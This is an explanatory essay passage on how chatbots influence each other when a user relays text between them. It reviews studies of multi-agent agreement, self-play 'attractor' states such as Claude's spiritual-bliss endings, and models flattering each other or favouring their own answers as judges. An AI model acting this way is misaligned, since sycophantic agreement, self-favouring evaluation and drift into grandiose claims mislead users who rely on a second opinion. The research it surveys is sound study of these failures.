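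The puzzle is famous, so the reasoning mode may have reproduced a memorized answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of its groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao didn't repeat that version with messages hidden, so the copies might have made the same mistake without reading each other's messages.

How often the copies agreed depended partly on their instructions. Without an instruction to stay in role, 98.7% of the chat-mode groups agreed fully. Telling each copy to act as its assigned participant lowered this to 81.7%, and reminding each copy of its starting answer every turn did not lower it further. This suggests that Nadia might get a more independent answer by giving B a sceptical role, but Shao did not test a sceptical role or a group that mixed models from different companies.

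Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no agreed answer. In these discussions, the model copies held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the students did. Five discussions are too few to establish much, but they are a reason not to assume that models always agree more readily than people. Nadia's theory falls between the two tasks, because it has a right answer but no chatbot can look it up or prove it in a paragraph.

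### Telling models how they stand to each other

When Nadia told A that "an independent reviewer" agreed, she described a relationship as well as passing on an opinion. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions matter. They formed teams of three different models and added a few sentences to each model's standing instructions. These sentences described the models' attitude (how favourably they regarded each other), trust (how far they trusted each other's statements) or influence (how they responded to each other's opinions), with each set to fully positive or fully negative.

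On opinion questions, positive descriptions produced more agreement than negative ones in all six comparisons. But positive descriptions raised agreement above the level with no description in only two of the six cases, attitude and trust in a team of open models. In the other four, the difference arose because negative descriptions lowered agreement.

Influence, which is closer to an instruction to follow others than to friendliness, had the largest effect. On hard exam questions where the team of open models disagreed at first, full agreement rose from 33.8% under negative influence to 76.9% under positive influence, but the share of those agreements that were right fell from 67% to 58%. As a result, the team was unanimously wrong on 32% of the questions instead of 11%.

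On questions with right answers, teams given a fully positive description of their relationship were less accurate than teams given no description in 10 of 12 comparisons. A neutral description lowered accuracy in all 12. Any remark about the relationship seems to affect these models, and people who relay text often add such remarks.

### Why B may like A's prose

B may also approve of A's text because of how it is written. A 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues gave language models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they preferred. All five models chose products described by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The researchers called this difference AI–AI bias.

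The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so the data can also be used to test whether each model prefers its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, compared how often each model chose its own descriptions and those of the other models, adjusting for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge favoured model text. On average, a model's own writing had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is compatible with no advantage. The study would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but it could easily have missed one below three.

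Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a stake in whether models share the same taste, but the calculations use the original researchers' public counts. A more serious limit is that none of the five models is newer than 2024.

Newer models did favour their own work in a medical test. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the advantage.

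The two results may be compatible. In the product test, the human and the model described the same item from the same facts, but a medical answer also contains a clinical judgement. A model may rank its own answer highly because it reaches the same judgement again. Żatuchin offers this explanation for an older test in which models seemed to prefer passages they had written. It also fits another finding by Ansari and colleagues, that telling the judges who had written each answer weakened the preference by about a tenth of a place. If the models had favoured answers because their own names were attached, this should have strengthened the preference.

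This gives Nadia another reason to consult a rival model rather than a fresh conversation with A. But the rival may still rate A's prose higher than a human reader would.

### Does the author's name matter?

A person who pastes text also decides whether to say where it came from. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four human-written documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". The models saw the filename as text in the prompt, much as they would see "Claude wrote this" typed above a quotation.

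The labels had small effects on average. Compared with a neutral filename or "Sergey", a chatbot's name lowered the scores Gemini gave by 0.20 points and GPT's by 0.09, and raised Claude's by 0.12. None of the three showed a large preference for its own company's label over its rivals'. The effects were larger for some documents. Claude scored a short economics answer 0.75 points higher under its own label than under a rival's, but a book extract 0.56 points lower.

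Popov then repeated the test with 90 model-written texts, which are closer to what Nadia pasted. All three models scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a chatbot's name than under a person's. With no author in the filename, GPT and Gemini favoured texts by their own company's model by 0.34 and 0.55 points, while Claude marked its own down by 0.28. So the writing had a larger effect than the name.

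The way the text arrived also mattered. In an exploratory check with the economics answer, the Claude label raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt. In a different set-up, the label made no difference to text in the prompt and lowered the score of an uploaded file from 4.77 to 4.49. So Nadia can't count on a label to make B stricter. These scores were also for writing, and B could give a page a low score and still accept its claims.

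### From debates to pasted text

None of these experiments put a person between the models, but the calculation about conferring still applies because it doesn't depend on how A's output reaches B. If B moves toward A's opinion as readily when A is wrong as when A is right, the two will agree more often, and each agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

Shao's result for hidden messages probably applies here in the same direction, but the effect may differ in size. The DeepSeek copies read other copies of themselves discussing cards, whereas B reads a different model's praise. B also starts without an answer of its own. In a debate, each model normally answers before it reads the others, so it has a position to defend and researchers can compare its first answer with its final one.

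A debate also has no user with a stake in the outcome, so these experiments don't capture B's sycophancy toward Nadia and might understate how readily B agrees. But a user who asks for objections could make B less ready to agree.

The relational descriptions are further from Nadia's case. Shen and colleagues put them in the models' standing instructions, where every team member could see them, and say they didn't test interaction with people. We don't know whether "an independent reviewer agrees" has a similar effect in a user's message. The preference for model-written prose is also untested in a case like hers, because the models in those experiments chose between two texts, while B had only one. Popov's labels were closest in form to pasted text, but no one asked those models whether a theory was true.

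Nadia can recover one advantage of a debate by asking B about the towns before pasting in A's reply. She would then have B's own opinion and could see whether it changed. If B approved only after reading A's reply, she should look for a new fact or argument that explains the change. If there is none, she should rely on B's first answer.

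## Where a model's conversations with itself end up

In self-play, where two copies of a model exchange messages without a person relaying them, the conversation sometimes drifts into mystical or grandiose talk. This is the strongest argument that Nadia, and perhaps Allan Brooks, encountered something chatbots tend to do anyway.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known evidence is in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model. The researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them a short prompt such as "You have complete freedom", with no topic or task.

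The conversations went through similar stages. The copies greeted each other and quickly began to discuss consciousness and whether they had experiences. Then they thanked each other profusely, and the talk turned spiritual or poetic, with themes of cosmic unity and some Sanskrit. Late messages were often just a few emoji, a "Namaste" or blank space that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training for such behaviour.

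People often overstate how common the full sequence was. The card's figure of 90–100% is for discussions of consciousness, which came early, but the forum comment *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says that about 100% of open-ended conversations ended in bliss. The card says only that "most" conversations had reached the later themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30. Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns suggest that this was a large majority, since "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, 54 times on average. However, the counts don't show whether the models were expressing rapture or just saying goodbye in flowery language.

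A few odd conversations also skew the averages. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, or 3,000 in all, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation, and fewer than one conversation in five had any. This is slight evidence against Lopez's view that Claude's bliss and the Reddit personas' spiral talk are the same thing. The gratitude and the talk of awakening do look alike, but the spiral was a minor motif in Claude's self-play.

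The growth of some claims matters more for the dispute about drift. In one transcript, the copies begin with tentative questions about how each of them handles uncertainty. By the middle, one tells the other that they have become "living proof of consciousness's self-transcendent nature" and compares their conversation to the holographic principle, an idea from theoretical physics. Neither had received new information in between, and no user had asked for this amplification.

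In automated behaviour tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, it still entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one of these, an automated auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Opus 4 started by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes, cryptocurrency and dead drops, and finished with lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

This is better evidence for the models' role than the open-ended chats are, because the context was full of material that could have led the conversation elsewhere. But the other party wasn't a person, and a human user would probably have asked what had happened to the darknet nodes.

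According to the same card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Opus 4 for signs of extreme happiness in the model, and flagged 1,787. Joyful explorations of consciousness made up 3.87% of those, or about 70 conversations, which is roughly 0.03% of the whole sample. So a state that two copies reached most of the time was very rare when one speaker was a person, though the screening may have missed some cases and most everyday chats are probably much shorter than 30 turns.

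### What later Claude models did

Anthropic ran the experiment again for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, this time comparing several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, all opening with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
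| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The 32% for Opus 4.1 isn't comparable to the "most" in the earlier card, because the later card counts only long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

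The topic of these conversations changed less clearly than their endings did. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Yet the conversations labelled "uncertainty" for Mythos Preview are mostly about uncertainty over its own experience. It typically opens by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed description of its experience. A different labelling scheme could have put many of those conversations under consciousness. Opus 4's copies started out uncertain and ended in cosmic certainty, while Mythos Preview's often stayed uncertain and then couldn't find a way to say goodbye.

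In one example, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, wrote a sonnet together and tried to end the conversation. One promised not to reply if another symbol came, and the other thanked it and agreed to stop. The conversation then continued with a turtle emoji and more goodbyes.

The experiment's rules help explain this, because the software kept asking for replies until turn 30, even if the copies had nothing left to say. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end the conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The famous endings therefore come from conversations that continued long after the models would have ended them. In a relayed loop, the person does what the software did, and neither chatbot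 can end the conversation.

Mythos Preview also escalated when its partner said almost nothing. In another test in the same card, a user typed only "hi", over and over. After about seven turns of confused replies, the model usually started some form of entertainment, such as an invented story, and built on it for 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. One run produced a saga about eleven animals and a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

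The user supplied no ideas, so the model invented everything in the stories. They were openly fiction, and nobody came to believe that Lord Bye-ron was real. The test shows that a model will raise the stakes of its own material without encouragement, but not that it will start to present that material as true.

Anthropic seems to have stopped publishing self-play tests after April. Its 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Fable 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) have no section on self-play. The September card scores "spiritual behavior", meaning unprompted prayers, mantras or proclamations about the cosmos, in more than 4,000 automated investigations per model, and reports no meaningful differences among the recent models it compared. But an investigator model led those conversations, so they can't show what two copies of a model would do if left alone.

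*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model welfare assessment in the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November, as containing few surprises. A return of the bliss ending would presumably have been one.

### GPT, Grok and other models

Self-play doesn't always end in spiritual talk, so the cause of such endings need not be something all chatbots share. For the 2026 forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a researcher ran many models against themselves for 30 turns, using five open-ended starting prompts and telling each copy only that it was a helpful assistant. For most of the well-known models, all five prompts led to roughly the same kind of ending, but that ending differed from one model to the next.

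Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to build things. In one conversation, they drafted a "Growth Contract", a plan for somebody's career, and revised it to version 3 and then 3.1. Conversations between copies of Grok 4.1 Fast ended in strings of invented words, such as "HYPERBIGBANG, GOD-BRO!" The language escalated as the words got bigger, but it no longer contained any claim that a reader could believe or doubt.

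GPT-5.2's habit was hard to suppress. The researcher asked two copies to talk about climbing, and they ended up in an endless loop. The researcher then explicitly forbade the model's usual systems, mathematics and code. When the copies could choose their own topic under this ban, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 they had produced a full branching decision system. When the researcher combined the ban with the climbing topic, the copies stayed on climbing, but by the end they were analysing chains of failure much as an engineer would. Three runs gave similar results. Similarly, if Nadia tells B at the start not to flatter her, B may no longer be following that instruction twenty messages later.

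These trials are small, with five conversations for most models, and they rely mainly on the researcher's own reading of the transcripts. A commenter on the post added a rough check by compressing the transcripts, since repetitive text compresses well. Conversations between copies of the same model shrank to between a tenth and a fifteenth of their size for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Those between copies of Arcee's Trinity Large shrank to about one fifty-seventh, so the copies were mostly repeating themselves.

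The variety of endings weakens the claim that models in general become grandiose when they talk to themselves. Self-play conversations reliably drift, but only some models' conversations become grandiose, and Claude's stopped doing so within a few months. The variety strengthens the claim that the model helps determine where a conversation ends up, because no person takes part in any of the trials and the endings still differ by model.

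### A small bias at every turn

When Bowman and Fish, who both work at Anthropic, discussed the bliss state in *Claude Finds God*, their interviewer described it as a kind of feedback loop. Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the loop amplifies a slight bias in Claude's character. Alexander supposes that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that Claude settled on a character who is "kind of a hippie". Such a bias would hardly show in one answer about a spreadsheet, but in self-play each copy replies to a message that already has it and adds a little more, so the conversation drifts.

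Suppose one model talks to itself and each reply contains 5% more spiritual language than the message before it, while another model's replies each contain 5% less. After 30 turns, the first model uses about 4.3 times as much spiritual language as at the start (1.05^30), and the second uses about 0.2 times as much (0.95^30). Nobody could tell the two models apart from a single reply, yet by turn 30 the first produces twenty times as much spiritual language as the second. A modest change in training could therefore explain why Claude's bliss ending suddenly disappeared.

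If 2% of the first message is spiritual, the illustration's gain of 1.05 a turn raises this to only about 9% by turn 30, which is too little to count as bliss. Reaching 50% would take a gain of about 1.11 a turn. A constant gain also doesn't produce an attractor. If one conversation starts with twice as much spiritual language as another, it still has twice as much at the end, and a conversation that starts with none never acquires any.

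Another simple model fits better, in which every reply closes a tenth of the gap between the current message and the style that the language model favours. After 30 turns, only 4% of the original gap would be left. Two conversations that began 50 percentage points apart would finish about 2 points apart, which is what "attractor" means. After seven turns, about half of the gap would remain, which fits the conversations that Opus 4 ended at around that point. Those had the gratitude but not the silence.

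Experiments based on the children's game of telephone show this kind of pull in text. In a 2024 study, Jérémy Perez and colleagues arranged language models in chains, where each model received a text from the one before and passed on its own version. Depending on the trial, the models were told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Biases too slight to matter in a single step built up along the chain, and texts that started out different became more alike.

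The pull was stronger when the instruction left more freedom. It was also stronger for toxicity than for length, so some properties of a text can drift much further than others. Both findings fit self-play, where the prompt is extremely open. They also suggest that Nadia takes a bigger risk when she asks B to develop her theory than when she asks B to summarize it.

Models in a telephone chain see only the latest version, whereas two chatbots in conversation keep the whole exchange in their contexts. This could slow the drift, because the sober opening is still there to read, or speed it up, because each copy sees a growing record of itself talking in a certain way. The telephone results don't show which effect is larger.

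Compounding also can't fully explain Claude's behavior, because the copies of Opus 4 raised consciousness at once, before there was anything to compound. In one example from Anthropic's later card, a copy opens by asking the other what kind of consciousness it has. Compounding can explain how the conversations moved from philosophy to bliss, but something else must explain why they started with philosophy. Anthropic hasn't published turn-by-turn measurements, which would show whether the spiritual language increased steadily or suddenly.

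### Two assistants with nothing to do

Companies train chatbots to help people with tasks. In self-play, both copies are ready to help, but neither needs help. In the GPT-5.2 transcript, for example, one copy tries to finish the Growth Contract by asking the other for the details of its career. The other replies that it needs the same details from the first, which then explains that it can't supply them.

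On this account, copies without a task turn to their own situation and each other. An AI that has nobody to help and another AI to talk to will naturally ask what the other is like. Each answer is appreciative, because training rewards appreciation, and there is no problem to solve that would end the exchange. Anthropic noticed something similar in the April 2026 experiment, where some pairs invented a small project, but the structure faded within a few turns, and the copies then either signalled that they wanted to stop or began to loop.

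Giving the models a task reduces the drift but doesn't always prevent it, which suggests that the lack of a task isn't the whole cause. Opus 4 reached bliss in about 13% of the task-based tests, compared with most of the free conversations, even though the tests allowed more turns. The comparison is loose because the tests also replaced the free-talking copy with an auditor that had a purpose. But GPT-5.2 also returned to systems after a request to talk about climbing, and Ko and Geiping found that attractors emerge in discussions with assigned topics.

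In another test from the forum post, one copy played a human user, which should have made the exchange more like a normal conversation. Grok's copies avoided cosmic word salad but wandered into fantasy football, video-game bosses and recipes for sausages in beer. Claude mainly found more inventive ways to leave, such as announcing that it was closing the tab. The pretend user changed where the conversations ended up but didn't give them a purpose, perhaps because a model in that role has no real task to complete.

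Several commenters on the post thought that people would do no better. They suggested that two prisoners in adjoining cells would tell each other their best stories and then run out. That's a fair point, and no one has run the comparison with people. But people get hungry, fall asleep and hear noises in the corridor, all of which change the subject, while a chatbot in self-play receives only the other copy's text. Nadia has a life outside the chat, but if she passes only the models' own prose between A and B, they get almost as little new information about the world as two copies would.

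### Falling back into repetition

The same researcher also theorized that a long, strange conversation takes a model so far from its chat training that it reverts to being a base model. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

Base models repeat themselves. In a 2019 paper, Ari Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, an early base model, write by choosing highly probable continuations, and it often fell into loops. They found that a phrase became more probable each time it occurred, so the loops reinforced themselves. Choosing words more randomly largely avoided the problem. This feedback loop arose without a character, a preference or a conversation partner.

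A commenter on the forum post found something similar by feeding a tiny model's output back to it for 100,000 tokens. When its context held only the last 64 tokens, the model kept escaping from loops. With the same randomness but 256 tokens of context, its output became almost entirely predictable by about token 15,000 and stayed that way. One small model is weak evidence about ChatGPT, but the result fits the idea that having more repetition in context makes it harder for a model to stop repeating itself.

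To test the theory on chat models, the researcher used OLMo, a family of models whose makers publish versions saved at many points in training. Early in the stage where the model learns from example answers, its copies repeated lists of safety policies to each other. Later in that stage, under all five starting prompts, they ended up trading the same two messages word for word. After the model was then trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, the conversations became more varied and included programming tutorials and a fantasy story with an advancing plot.

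So far this fits the theory, since more training meant less mechanical repetition, but the last stage, reinforcement learning, doesn't. Early versions of the model from this stage produced the richest conversations, on physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had turned into what the post calls "pure zen". More training had produced the spiritual ending, so it can't be a return to the base model's behavior.

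The OLMo result is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's account, because OLMo isn't Claude and has no reason to share its character. Perhaps assistants write about stillness and gratitude when they have nothing left to discuss, or perhaps OLMo picked up the style from text that other chatbots had written. With only five conversations per version, the zen could also be partly luck. Reversion to repetition probably explains the loops in weaker models, and it may contribute to the emoji exchanges, which are also repetitive. But it doesn't explain why one model's copies thank the universe and another's design a decision tree.

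### Does the model want to end up there?

Claude may end up in the bliss state because it likes it, since with no user to please, each copy can steer the conversation wherever it wants. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described them as joyous, assuming it had experiences at all, and thought such conversations should continue.

That testimony is weak evidence on its own, because Opus 4 tends to respond warmly to whatever it reads, and these transcripts were full of warm text in its own style. Its choices are better evidence, and they mostly count against the testimony. Copies that could leave did so after about seven turns, before the bliss began. They may not have known it was coming, so this doesn't prove that they would have left once it started. Still, a model that strongly wanted this state would probably have stayed for it.

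In separate tests, Anthropic offered Opus 4 pairs of tasks and recorded which one it did. The model avoided harmful tasks and favoured those that let it choose what to do, but showed no consistent preference for particular topics. The topics were broad, such as science or the humanities, so the tests could have missed a preference for mysticism.

In the clearest counterexample, copies of Mythos Preview kept saying that they wanted to finish, but more than half of their conversations ended in talk about failing to do so. These endings did not match what the copies said they wanted. One commenter on the forum post compared such states to eating every crisp in the bowl when you are already full. In both cases, each step follows easily from the last, whether or not anyone wants the result.

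### The same model from a different start

Nearly all these experiments began with a human-written phrase like "You have complete freedom" or "Go wherever feels right". A commenter on the forum post thought these phrases themselves sounded like something a hippie would say, and suggested a drier opening that described the exchange as a test. The researcher was somewhat worried about this too but expected the wording to matter little, because GPT-5.2 had behaved much the same when asked about climbing. Nobody has reported the same check for Claude Opus 4, whose conversations ended up sounding the most like their prompt.

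For GPT-4o, the starting point mattered a lot. Most of the Reddit cases started with this model, so if the models alone produced the drift, two copies of it should drift toward spirals and awakening. They did not when Lopez tried it with the setup from the forum post. The copies discussed, in numbered steps, how schools should consult their stakeholders about AI. Another commenter had run about 30 such conversations from slightly different open-ended prompts. None produced a spiral persona, and most ended by repeating bullet points about some future technology.

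Then Lopez had a spiral persona called Fi talk with plain GPT-4o. The plain copy could see only Fi's messages, not its description, but was soon writing about sanctuary, stillness and breath in the same style. According to Lopez, such personas are very hard to bring out in a test, but once one is present, the conversation reliably ends up in this kind of writing.

GPT-4o therefore had at least two attractors, and the early messages decided which one a conversation reached. Lopez ran these trials in 2026, possibly on a different version of GPT-4o from the one Reddit users had in April 2025, and a more agreeable version might have reached the spirals without a person. But if the result also holds for the earlier version, the spirals required both the model and a person, because GPT-4o would stay in a mystical state once there but never entered one in about 30 attempts without a person.

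## What happens when two different models talk

Nadia's two chatbots come from different companies, so B may not share A's habits. B could slow the drift by steering the conversation away from where A would take it. It could also pick up A's habits, as plain GPT-4o did when Lopez connected it to a spiral persona, and then add its own.

Conversations between models with different training can still become repetitive. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two base models from different developers, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, and gave them no instructions. Each conversation began with a single sentence, such as the opening of a novel or a news article, and the models then took turns adding up to 50 tokens. Within 25 rounds, 35 of the 50 conversations were stuck in a loop. One started with train stations at night,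 moved on to coffee shops and ended as a list of visits to the local pharmacy, post office and library. The researchers didn't connect either model to itself, so we can't tell whether mixing them delayed the loops. Each model also saw only its partner's latest output, as in the telephone experiments.

Chat models also grow alike because they adapt to the way their partner writes. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave copies of GPT-4o different writing styles and had them discuss what makes a day good. They then checked whether the grammatical patterns one speaker used in the second half of a conversation were more likely to appear in its partner's first half than in an unrelated conversation. The odds were about 22% higher for GPT-4o, close to the 26% that the same method gave for telephone calls between people.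 So if B starts to sound like A, Nadia can infer little from that about whether A's argument persuaded B.

### How far one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping measured this kind of influence between models from different companies. Their mixed pairings used seven models, mostly small and inexpensive, on 20 topics ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. The instructions told each model that it was in a "vibrant online discussion forum" and that it "intrinsically" held a particular view. After 20 turns, Ko and Geiping compared each model's last message with its last message on the same topic in self-play.

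To make the comparison, they used software that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for messages of similar meaning. Each list is a point in 384-dimensional space. They subtracted the topic's average from each point so that debates about zoos and tax could appear on the same map. A model's endpoint is the position of its last message.

Let *a* be A's endpoint in self-play and *b* be B's. When the two models talk to each other, A ends at *m* and B ends at *n*. Partnerward pull is how far A has moved from its own self-play endpoint toward B's, as a share of the distance between them:

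pull on A = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results, which picks out the part of A's movement that points at B. A pull of 0 means that A got no closer to B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it went all the way. The other two measures are

dominance of B over A = pull on A − pull on B

contraction = 1 − |*m* − *n*| / |*a* − *b*|

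Contraction is the share of the original distance that disappears when the models talk.

Suppose A's self-play endpoint is at (0, 0) on a flat map and B's is at (10, 0). After they talk, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (9, 4). The pull on A is 0.3 and the pull on B is 0.1, so B dominates A by 0.2. They are now 6 apart instead of 10, a contraction of 40%. If B had instead ended at (9, −4), the pulls would be the same but the contraction would be zero, because two models can each move toward the other's habits without ending up closer together.

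### What the pairings showed

Contraction averaged 23.6% over the 17 pairings, with wide variation between them. The models usually ended closer together than in self-play but stayed recognisably different.

| Pairing | Contraction | Dominant model | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini | 0.25 |
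| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Neither clearly | 0.04 |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash | 0.33 |

In four pairings, the 95% interval for contraction included zero. When measured with different software for turning text into numbers, Grok and Gemini Flash ended 13% further apart than in self-play, so pairing two models can also move their outputs further apart.

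Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and clearly dominated four of its five partners. The exception was Qwen, which dominated every other model it was paired with. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, so the result doesn't show that it would move as much with other partners.

Chance also inflates the pull figures. A model's conversations don't always end in the same place. If its recorded self-play endpoint was unusual, its next conversation will probably end somewhere more typical, and the formula counts part of that shift as movement toward the partner. In the extreme case where every endpoint is a random draw from the same distribution, the pull averages 0.5 even though neither model influenced the other. Contraction averages about zero in that case, so it is safer evidence that the models affect each other.

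However, chance is a poor explanation for Claude Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash, because it should inflate the pull most for models whose endpoints vary a lot. Gemini Flash's self-play endpoints varied least from topic to topic, but its average pull was 0.54, twice that of Claude Haiku, whose endpoints varied about four times as much. Ko and Geiping also ran Qwen and Grok in both orders, and Qwen dominated by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.26). But the direction of dominance changed in 7 of the 17 pairings when they averaged the endpoints across topics before calculating dominance, so the closer results are weak evidence of which model dominates.

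The models also moved sideways, off the line between the two self-play endpoints, by an average of 0.82 of the line's length. Most of this is ordinary variation between topics, since Ko and Geiping found a sideways distance of 0.75 when they replaced a model's endpoint with one from its self-play on a different topic. This is mild evidence against the idea that two chatbots together reach somewhere neither would go alone, although Gemini Flash moved sideways noticeably more than its usual variation would explain.

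All of this depends on whether the endpoints of a model's conversations with itself are a meaningful baseline. Ko and Geiping conclude that where a conversation ends depends more on the model than on the topic. In one test, they divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and count any score above 1 as separation. This test can't support their conclusion, because the score is always above 1, and two models with identical habits would score 2. Another test weakly supports it. On a clustering scale from −1 to 1, grouping the endpoints by model scores 0.07 and grouping them by topic scores −0.03. It is fair to call these regions "attractors" if the word means a broad valley rather than a single point.

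### Which habits pass across

Positions on a map don't show what a second model would do to Nadia's theory. Ko and Geiping therefore had another language model score each message for traits such as flattery (praise of the partner or the conversation), commentary on the conversation itself, and force (how firmly a message commits to its claims). The last three columns give the average change in a model's partners compared with those partners' self-play.

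| Model | Its own flattery (0 to 1) | Partners' flattery | Partners' commentary | Partners' force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.52 | +0.12 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.48 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Nemotron | 0.35 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.28 | −0.04 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.11 |

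The three models that flattered most also made their partners flatter more. Claude Haiku and Grok slightly reduced their partners' flattery, but Grok made partners more forceful while Claude Haiku made them less so. So whether B reduces A's habits depends on which model B is and which habit worries Nadia. If she chose Grok to reduce flattery, she might get a more confident version of the same theory.

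In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began with mild appreciation. By the end, they had stopped adding anything about uniforms and were praising each other in almost the same words every time. Gemini repeatedly called its partner's thoughtfulness and dedication "truly inspiring", and GPT-4o mini thanked it for an enriching exchange.

Claude Haiku had a different effect on Gemini Flash Lite in a debate about banning phones in schools. After the two had agreed on nearly everything, Claude asked whether they had "actually stress-tested this consensus" or had only found common ground and were reinforcing it. Nadia would want a second chatbot to ask that question. Gemini called it a "critical metacognitive insight" and said it deeply appreciated Claude's willingness to pause. Gemini also agreed when Claude later described the pattern of their discussion, in which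 Gemini would take a position, Claude would complicate it, Gemini would absorb the complication, and the discussion would become more abstract.

So Claude's scepticism changed what the two talked about, but Gemini could respond to each objection by praising it. Comments about a conversation aren't evidence about its subject, so if B tells A that they may be agreeing too easily, and A congratulates B on noticing, the exchange doesn't give Nadia a sixth town.

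### Positions didn't harden

Ko and Geiping tested whether the models' opinions became more extreme over 20 turns, as they should have if models simply amplified whatever they discussed. After every turn, each model rated six statements about its topic, such as "I support tuition-free public college," on a scale from 1 to 5.

Opinions didn't consistently grow more extreme. When copies of a model talked without assigned sides, they settled at a level typical of that model. Grok leaned toward support, and Claude Haiku stayed just below the midpoint. In the mixed debates, Grok held a strong position throughout, while the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral whichever side they were assigned. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to favour it.

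The tone changed much more than the opinions. Two chatbots can become very warm toward each other while their opinion of free college stays the same or softens. Over all the conversations, agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last on a scale from −1 to 1, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hedging is language that weakens a claim, like A's remark that five towns is a small sample. Much of the late text made no claim to hedge, so the drop isn't clear evidence of amplification. By the last turns, about half of GPT-4o mini's output was social or transitional, with no argument in it.

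### From policy debates to somebody's discovery

The debate about free college differs from Nadia's loop in ways that matter most for this last result. The debaters began on opposite sides, so two agreeable models would be expected to move toward the middle. A and B both begin on Nadia's side, so agreeing with each other takes them further in the same direction. The self-play without assigned sides is a closer match, and opinions didn't keep getting more extreme there either. But those copies were discussing familiar public questions, for which the standard objections are in the models' training data, and nobody has published objections to Nadia's rule.

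The questionnaire would also have missed how her theory grew, because it measures only how strongly a model supports a fixed statement. A could rate "These five towns follow a rule" at 4 throughout, while the conversation moved on to medieval Europe. To detect that, the researchers would have had to track the claims themselves as well as how firmly the models held them. As in the other debate experiments, no user had a stake in the outcome.

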